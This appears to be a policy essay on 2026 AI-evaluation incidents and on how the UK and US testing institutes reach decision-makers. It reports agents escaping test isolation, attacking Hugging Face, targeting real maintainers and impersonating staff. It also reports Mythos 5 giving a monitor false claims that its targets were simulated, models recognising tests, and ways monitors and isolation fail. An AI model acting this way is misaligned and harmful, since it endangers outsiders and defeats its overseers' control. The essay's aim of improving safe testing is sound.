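This calculation assumes that each catch is independent, which may be too optimistic. Mythos 5 often claimed, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. For example, it inferred that a project's maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file for AI coding tools. A monitor that accepted this explanation once could accept it all 17 times. The monitor should therefore also check facts that the agent's explanation can't change, such as whether an address belongs to the test network.

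Anthropic and AISI have described Anthropic's monitoring differently. Järviniemi and colleagues, citing Anthropic's own analysis, wrote that a monitor Anthropic used to review completed runs would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in an incident at the company. Anthropic said its internal systems would have immediately flagged the behaviour in AISI's test, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. The statements concern different incidents and perhaps different systems, so both could be true. An institute should still test any monitor on records of real incidents before trusting it.

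AISI now designs its tests on the assumption that a capable model may try to go beyond its task, and it limits in advance how far the model could get. It has also added checks that a task is correctly specified and that a model can solve it by the intended route. These checks don't catch everything. AISI's later Zero Energy range had a misconfigured router, but the range had no internet connection, so the mistake affected the test result without putting outsiders at risk.

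Isolation is especially important for an open-ended range like Zero Energy, which has no planned solution and may not be solvable. If AISI is right that near-impossible tasks encourage rule-breaking, such a test is among the most dangerous to connect to the internet.

On 1 October AISI described all this as the first phase of its work, and it resumed most of its evaluation activity. It had also promised to audit past evaluations for similar behaviour it might have missed. When AISI published its alignment investigation on 23 October, the non-profit METR had not yet carried out a planned independent review.

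### What a safer test loses

An agent without internet access can't look up a manual or download a tool it didn't expect to need, so it may fail at something a real attacker could do with the same model. Two models solved the Zero Energy range offline, which suggests that this limitation is often tolerable. It would matter more in a test of how well an agent can research a company or deceive its staff.

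Evaluators can replace some of what is missing. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that OpenAI built an "offline world" of saved web pages for its agents. Diario TI's *Proponen evaluar agentes de IA* describes a proposal by the writer Ava Callegari to widen agents' access in stages. An agent would start with simulated networks and copies of online services, then move to monitored systems with approved destinations and decoy data. Evaluators would allow contact with outside systems only in exceptional cases, with a list of permitted destinations and human approval. For tests of deception, an institute could recruit volunteers who know that an AI model may try to mislead them at some point.

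Another weakness of simulations is that models may recognise them. Järviniemi and colleagues excluded GPT-6 Astra from their replay of the July incident because it showed too much awareness of being in a simulation. They also suspect that Claude Opus 5.5 behaved better than earlier Anthropic models partly because it more often noted that it might be in an alignment test.

They recommend treating bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even if the model wrote that nothing was real. Mythos 5 wrote the same thing when its target was a real person.

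### Similar incidents elsewhere

AISI's accident was one of several in 2026. CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents* reports that Anthropic disclosed three incidents on 30 July and paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models for several weeks. In October, agents in another organisation's test attempted exploits on Epoch AI's website, according to Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*.

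| Test | How the agents got internet access | What they did | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's cyber ranges, July | AISI allowed it | Targeted an open-source project and its maintainer | AISI |
| OpenAI's internal cyber test, July | They exploited an unknown flaw in a server that supplied software packages | Broke into Hugging Face | Diario TI |
| Irregular's hacking puzzles with OpenAI models, reported to OpenAI on 29 July | Misconfiguration | Broke into a real website | OpenAI |
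| Outside tests of Claude models, disclosed 30 July | Misconfiguration | Gained access to other systems | CNA |
| Trajectory Labs' alignment evaluation, October | Not stated | Probed Epoch AI's website and impersonated staff | Epoch AI |

The model's mistake was easier to understand than Mythos 5's because Irregular had told the models that they had no internet access, and the name of its fictional target happened to match a real domain. Irregular reported related incidents with other developers' models in the same environment, so one contractor's error can affect several companies.

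Checking the network settings would probably have prevented Irregular's incident, but not AISI's, where the connection was deliberate. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI had tried to isolate the models, but they broke out. Evaluators therefore need to review the decision to connect a test, check that the isolation works and watch the agent in case it still gets out.

Even a few limited internet connections can be hard to secure. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI kept some for purposes such as logging and authentication. In September, an agent in training escaped and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI then had other agents look for weaknesses, and they found some in almost every service that still gave limited internet access, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI resumed training its most advanced models without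 any internet access.

### Two readings of the incident

One reading is that AISI was not ready to run such tests. It had better network controls but didn't use them in its cyber ranges, and it took three days to notice that agents were targeting members of the public. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) wrote that AISI had "accidentally attacked other companies". A government body has a particular duty to avoid harm, because the public pays for its tests and can't opt out of them.

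AISI's response can also be read as evidence that it could learn from problems and report them openly. It found the problem itself, published an account within a week and listed its own decisions among the causes. It then shared evidence with Anthropic and METR, and ran its next big cyber test offline.

AISI's report exposed the institute's own mistakes, so a wish to advertise powerful models is a weak explanation for it. Pinsent Masons reports that some commentators had suspected the summer's incidents were a stunt for that purpose.

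Both readings are partly right. AISI's earlier work had prepared it to investigate an agent and respond to a security alert, but not to protect outsiders from its own tests. The evidence that it has since learned to do this is still thin, because it comes mostly from AISI itself and covers only a few months. METR's review should provide better evidence.

There is little sign that AISI's openness about the incident made developers less willing to cooperate. Anthropic said it was grateful for AISI's "leadership on this incident", according to Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents targeted real people and organisations during cyber tests*. OpenAI let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before its September release. AISI had trouble getting other models that month, but ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* relayed reports that the White House was responsible, not the incident.

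### A procedure for a new institute

Before each test, someone outside the team running it should review the risks. The reviewer should ask what the agent could reach if it ignored every instruction, whom it could hurt and what has changed since the last approval. Approval should expire whenever a more capable model arrives, because AISI's main mistake was reusing a judgement it had made about weaker models. Even a full day's review for each test is short compared with a two-month pause.

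Tests should run in isolation by default. Before an agent starts, staff should try to reach the internet from its machine and check that no invented company name is a real domain. Each run also needs its own temporary accounts and passwords, so that one agent can't use what another has left behind.

Someone has to be on watch whenever a high-risk agent is running. An institute that can't staff nights and weekends should stop its runs on Friday evening, even if this uses up part of a short testing window. Automated monitoring should support the person on watch. Anthropic's newer system, for example, blocks a suspicious action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a human.

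The person on watch needs authority to stop any test at once, without asking the director or the developer. People hesitate to use that authority if stopping means losing scarce days with a model, so the access agreement could add back any time lost to a safety stop.

The institute should also rehearse its incident plan. It could send staff a false alert twice a year and time how long they take to end every run, cut off access to the models and work out who may have been affected. The plan should list contacts at each developer, the main online platforms and the national cyber security agency. In October the British government announced that AISI, the NCSC and a government department would develop ways to respond to and contain incidents involving agents, as Infosecurity Magazine reported.

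The plan should set deadlines for telling people. AISI notified OpenAI six days after the alert. AISI needed time to establish the facts, but meanwhile another evaluator could have been running the same model with the same open connection. A new institute could promise every developer involved a short warning within a day and send the details later.

The institute should warn the people affected before it publishes its account, which should cover its own mistakes as well as the model's conduct. The account should also give the total number of runs, as AISI did, because ten bad runs out of 122 would suggest a very different risk from ten out of 10,000. The institute can leave out names and technical details that would help an attacker, and give the full records to an independent reviewer who can check the published account.

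## Getting findings to those who decide

AISI and CAISI can't delay a release or order anyone to repair a network. Their findings matter only if someone who can do something about them hears them, believes them and acts. In 2026 both institutes faced the same series of alarming models and incidents, and British officials seem to have listened to their testers much more than American officials did.

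### Five routes from a test to a decision

The quickest route is to tell the developer privately, since its engineers can change the model or its filters before release. In September 2025, for example, OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker could have used them to control that computer remotely and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. CAISI's attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

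Developers are easier to persuade when the finding is a security flaw, because it harms them as well as their customers. They have less reason to act on a finding that a model is too capable, since capability is what they sell. Transformer points out that nobody at the AI companies or in the US government is legally required to listen to CAISI.

A finding can also appear in the system card, the report a developer publishes with a model. A credit like those AISI received in 2026 shows outsiders that the developer received the finding, but there is no clear public case of such a credit changing a customer's or a regulator's decision. The developer also chooses what the card includes, so the lack of any credit to CAISI is weak evidence that it found nothing, especially as some of its work may be classified.

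Institutes can brief ministers and security agencies on matters too sensitive to publish. The UK gave AISI a more direct route to ministers in August 2025. Under the UK government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister's AI adviser* (2025), AISI's chief technology officer would split her time between the institute and Number 10 and report directly to the Prime Minister and the technology secretary. The clearest example of a briefing that had an effect is the letter AISI's directors sent to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, in November 2026. He quoted it to MPs the next day and announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair. A cyberattack on a government department the week before had also pushed him to act.

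Public reports can reach people the institute has never met. After AISI published its evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said that many other countries wanted to learn from its work, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). Over the next two months AISI announced a closer partnership with Australia's institute and a joint statement with Germany, though it may already have been preparing both.

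Technical standards are the slowest route, but a standard can apply to every developer, while private feedback usually improves one company's product. In October the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) set out a plan to develop good practice with companies, which could later inform formal standards. The institute said it was "not seeking to mandate requirements". On 1 December the Prime Minister's office was still promising to provide details before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, so no developer could yet have changed its practice to follow them.

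### Thresholds agreed in advance

Most thresholds for acting on a dangerous capability are in AI companies' own safety policies. For example, a company might promise not to release a model that could substantially help a novice make a biological weapon until it has safeguards strong enough to prevent this.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that sixteen companies agreed to publish such policies at the Seoul summit in May 2024 and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve companies had published one. The policies' thresholds cover models that can help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, copy themselves, or automate AI research.

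An institute's finding rarely triggers these promises directly, because the company that made the promise also decides whether its model has crossed the threshold. The thresholds usually describe a harm rather than a test score. If a model answers 62 per cent of laboratory questions correctly, the company still has to judge whether that amounts to "substantial" help for a novice, and a planned release date gives it a reason to decide that it doesn't.

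Governments have promised even less. AISI's wrong forecast about Zero Energy didn't oblige anyone to act.

There are fair reasons to avoid a fully automatic response. If anyone can already download an equally capable model, delaying one company's release may achieve little. Test results also vary by chance. Suppose a government sets a threshold of success in at least half of ten attempts. A model with a true success rate of 40 per cent would meet it 37 per cent of the time, and a model with a true rate of 60 per cent would miss it 17 per cent of the time. With 40 attempts, these error rates fall to about 13 and 7 per cent.

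A government can allow for both problems by agreeing in advance who must hear about a result and what they must consider, with stronger steps as the evidence improves. The table gives an invented example for cyber tests, and none of the steps in it requires new legal powers.

| Result | Who hears, and when | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| A model solves the hardest range once | The developer and the cyber security agency, within a day | The institute checks the range for faults and makes more attempts |
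| The model succeeds in at least half of 40 attempts | The responsible minister, within three days | The minister asks the developer to delay or restrict the release, or records the reasons for not asking |
| A model that anyone can download does as well | Operators of essential services, within a week | The cyber security agency updates its advice and operators review their defences |

The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'* reports that on 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the US government to have legal authority to halt the development of a model that has become too powerful to contain easily. If a model crossed a threshold, the government could then order its developer to stop as well as request it. Lawmakers would have to decide what evidence justified the order and who could challenge it.

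### April: Claude Mythos Preview

AISI found in April that Mythos Preview was substantially more capable at cyberattacks than any model it had tested before, and published the evaluation that month. On 15 April two ministers warned business leaders that new models were becoming able to do work that had "previously required rare expertise" (Kendall and Jarvis, *AI cyber threats*, 2026). Richard Horne, the head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), made a similar appeal in the Financial Times (techUK, *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats*, 2026).

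The timing suggests that AISI's work influenced the ministers, but they might have written anyway, because news of what such models could do was already public. AISI let them check the claims with their own experts, which was one of the main reasons for creating the institute. The ministers offered only advice, and it is unclear how many businesses took it.

It is also unclear what CAISI told American officials about the model. The centre lost its new director that month, but it had experience from dozens of evaluations.

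### June: the restrictions on Mythos and Fable

In June the US government imposed export restrictions that barred foreign users from two newer Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Officials acted after discovering a jailbreak, and Anthropic took the models off the world market for several weeks, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, which retells a Financial Times report.

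A testing body should have been useful here, because officials needed to know how much dangerous help the jailbreak gave, whether Anthropic could fix it quickly and whether rival models had the same weakness. CAISI seems to have tested the model only days before it went offline, and officials reportedly briefed the centre's director, Chris Fall, on what the model could do.

Transformer concludes that CAISI's evaluations had little influence on the decision. The Commerce Department, which contains CAISI, formally imposed the restrictions, but Transformer describes the real decision as a contest between people close to the President, including chief of staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, former AI adviser David Sacks and several business leaders. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and officials, but Wiles and Bessent pressed the department to reopen access. CAISI also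 had only a minor role when the government delayed and then approved GPT-5.6.

Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records one peer telling the House of Lords that President Trump had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to act. If so, evidence that officials did not already have could hardly have mattered. Earlier testing ought to help most in this situation, and CAISI had done that testing.

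In the same debate a minister said that AISI had used both models before their release to identify risks, but this gave Britain no say in an American export decision. The clearest British response came from the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the work of government. Minval Politika reports that it ordered an urgent assessment of the risk of losing access to the most advanced models.

### July: the attack on Hugging Face

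The July attack on Hugging Face came from OpenAI's internal testing, and the company traced it to its agents on 20 July. A government that tests models just before release has little chance of catching such an event and depends on the developer to notice and report it.

AISI published its report on cheating in cyber tests on 21 July, four days before it began the test in which agents acted against real people. Despite the report's warning, AISI's staff left that test connected to the internet. An institute therefore needs a routine for getting findings to the people who approve its own tests, as well as to ministers.

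A House of Commons committee asked the government whether the rules for reporting such incidents were adequate, and whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still enough. In September Burnham committed the UK to working towards standards for developing AI securely. AISI, explaining its part in this work, said that risks were now emerging during development, which fits the lesson of the attack. But it attributed the work to rapid progress in general, so the attack was probably only one cause.

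In the US, President Trump responded to reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control by asking companies to police themselves. By early November his administration had not said how it would monitor them, according to ABC News. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other campaign groups had told Senate leaders that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to" and asked for compulsory, independent audits. Both institutes may have advised their governments privately after the attack, but neither government's main public response was clearly based on one of their findings.

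### December: Zero Energy

AISI finished testing GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy on 13 November and announced the result on 1 December, 18 days later. The NCSC published its own advice alongside AISI's report, so it must have known the result in advance. The public date is therefore weak evidence of how quickly AISI told the government.

Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, explained what a result from a simulated network meant for real ones. He thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own, given the security practices the NCSC often sees. AISI's report on the range could not have supported that judgement alone, because Zero Energy was only one network. Haigh also said the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation or avoid a capable security team.

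According to Help Net Security's summary of the advice, organisations should review any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier, fix known flaws within hours, and replace or disconnect internet-facing systems that they can't fix or monitor. Haigh expected models that anyone can download to reach a similar level during 2027, because they trail the leading models by four to six months. GPT-6 Astra was released in September 2026, so they could reach that level as early as January 2027.

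Much of the NCSC's advice repeated what other security agencies already recommended, so AISI's result mainly made it more urgent. Burnham also ordered a review of every government department's cyber defences, but 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* links the review to the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions. The NCSC's decision to issue its advice is the only one that clearly followed from the test.

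CAISI's view of the same models is unknown. It had largely stopped publishing six months earlier.

### The halt to CAISI's reports

The Commerce Department announced CAISI's agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May, but the page disappeared within a week, as Reuters reported in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). The department did not explain why. People familiar with the matter later said White House officials had told CAISI to remove it.

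In June, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models. The stated reason, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, was that the government was still implementing the President's new order on advanced AI. That could justify a short pause, since a government might reasonably want to settle who speaks for it before an agency publishes a finding that moves share prices or alerts an attacker. But the administration finished its testing framework in August, and CAISI was still not publishing its research in November.

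Some officials suspected another motive, that Cairncross and his allies wanted more control over testing. Others were annoyed that the order seemed to give a new group work CAISI was already doing. OpenAI defended CAISI and talked to the administration about preserving its power. Companies don't usually defend the bodies that test their products, and a sceptic might say OpenAI preferred a tester without legal powers to a security agency that could hold up a release.

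The halt was not complete, since the joint assessment of Kimi K3 came out in July. Its finding that a Chinese model trailed the leading American ones was unlikely to embarrass the White House or an American company. If CAISI can publish only findings of this kind, readers can't tell whether its silence about an American model is good or bad news.

Congress began asking about the halt in August. Outsiders also know little about the wider testing scheme. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the White House cyber office declined to give key documents about the scheme to a non-profit that had sued for them, despite an agreement in September.

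An institute should settle its publication policy before it has a controversial result. It could promise to publish a summary of every completed test within 30 days of a model's release, including the test conditions and main limitations but leaving out anything that would help an attacker. A minister or security agency that wanted to delay a summary would have to give a written reason and an end date, and the institute would say publicly that it was holding something back. CAISI's halt had no published end date, so a pause tied to one executive order could continue indefinitely without anyone having to justify it.

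### Closeness to political leaders

ABC News reported in November, citing two unnamed former officials, that the White House had recently asked CAISI's officials to report informally to one of its offices. Critics feared that the administration could alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry, though they did not point to any finding that had been changed. Others thought that closer contact with the President could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

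The June restrictions partly support the second view. CAISI had technical evidence, but the President was listening to other people. A testing body that never speaks to senior politicians may stay independent but have no influence.

The informality is the larger problem. If an official phones the centre and asks it to soften a report, there may be no record of the request, and Congress won't know whom to question. The UK's arrangement is also close, but its government announced whom Leung would report to. A formal reporting line and a duty to publish would let CAISI advise the White House while making interference easier to detect.

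Closeness to political leaders can also affect what AISI publishes. The Prime Minister asked the institute to publish its November letter, which supported the international agreement he was proposing. There is no sign that his office influenced the contents. But the public can't know whether he would also have asked for publication of a letter saying that the danger was small. A fixed rule on publication would remove that doubt.

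### AISI's dependence on the companies

Despite its influence in London, AISI did not get early access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that this was the first time the company had left the institute out of its pre-release testing. LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'* reports that when an opposition leader raised this in Parliament, Burnham agreed that AI posed risks to national security but announced no remedy. The Cabinet Office replied that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, which was true but did not address the lack of access to Mythos 5.1.

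AISI needs companies' permission to test their next models, which might tempt it to soften its findings about their current ones. Its record in 2026 suggests that it has mostly resisted this. In September it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. In October, after losing access to Mythos 5.1, it published its study of Mythos 5's attack on a real project. This record would not show whether AISI softened any findings in private.

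AISI has been less open to Parliament. On 7 September the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, that he had still not confirmed a meeting it had requested almost two months earlier. He may have been busy with AISI's own incident during that time, but MPs can't judge an institute's competence without meeting its staff.

The directors' warning to the Prime Minister also relied partly on the companies. De Zoete and Nate Burnikell signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) on 29 November. The letter warned about "recursive" self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human involvement. The Straits Times quotes the directors as saying that this prospect "has come a lot closer in recent months".

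The business magazine Inc. Russia reports that in August Claude did most of the work on 26 per cent of Anthropic's research tasks, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. It also reports that the average OpenAI researcher was supervising almost six eight-hour days' worth of agents' work every day, up from about half a day at the start of the year. The directors warned that people may not be able to check all this output, so companies would have to hand some of the checking to other AI systems.

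According to the same summary, the directors acknowledged that many of the figures were the developers' own estimates, and that shortages of computing power or data could slow progress. The figures are a better measure of how much work AI systems do than of how much faster research becomes. If six days of agents' work replace one day of a good researcher's, the speed-up is much smaller than the six days suggest. AISI can test a model itself, but it has to rely on companies for most of what it knows about their internal research.

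The letter also raised a problem for pre-deployment testing as a whole. Companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before release, and may never release some of them. A government whose access begins a few weeks before release would learn about these models late or not at all.

Besides setting up the Cabinet committee, Burnham offered AISI's expertise to other countries and promised to make AI safety the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. It is unclear how much of this was due to the letter. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes one commentator who thought he became "truly exercised" only after both the letter and the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions. AISI had existed throughout his time in office, but for most of it AI had seemed a minor issue for him.

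### Whether practice paid

These events partly test the claim that a government should practise evaluating models before an emergency. AISI had tests, staff and a working relationship with the NCSC when Mythos Preview arrived, and ministers had its findings within weeks. It seems very unlikely that a new body could have matched this. Other countries' interest modestly supports the same view, although they may also have lacked AISI's money and access.

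CAISI also had experience and well-regarded specialists, yet it reportedly had little influence on the June restrictions. Practice in testing models can give a government better evidence, but officials may still not use it.

Money explains part of the difference. AISI had almost six times the funding and could run more tests and write more reports, so it's not surprising that system cards mention it more often. But CAISI would have had to obey the order to stop publishing even with a budget of $100 million a year.

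Where an institute sits in government seems to matter less than some reformers hope. CAISI was already in the department that formally imposed the export restrictions, but its evidence had little influence. Moving it to the Department of Energy would not by itself have brought its director into the conversations between Wiles, Bessent and the President.

Political backing is the explanation that best fits the American events. CAISI's work led OpenAI to fix a product in 2025, but a year later CAISI was barely visible. By then the White House had removed one director and stopped CAISI's public reports, though CAISI probably hadn't lost its skill. Backing also helps explain the change in Britain, where the same institute got much more of the Prime Minister's attention in November than in July.

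The British testers also had an easier message to deliver. AISI's findings mostly led ministers to advise companies to improve their defences, which few people oppose. American officials were deciding whether one of their country's leading companies could sell its best products abroad, and even an experienced, well-funded testing body would have found it harder to be heard in that dispute.

Two institutes are too few to separate these explanations properly, because AISI had more money, steadier leadership and stronger political support at the same time. Jade Leung told The Star that she worried about "the relative speed of the technology compared to the institutions" that have to respond. Practice shortens the part of that response that an institute controls, from receiving a model to producing a finding. A better comparison may come if Congress gives CAISI more money while the halt on its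 reports continues. If its findings then began to shape decisions, money would have mattered more than the events of 2026 suggest.
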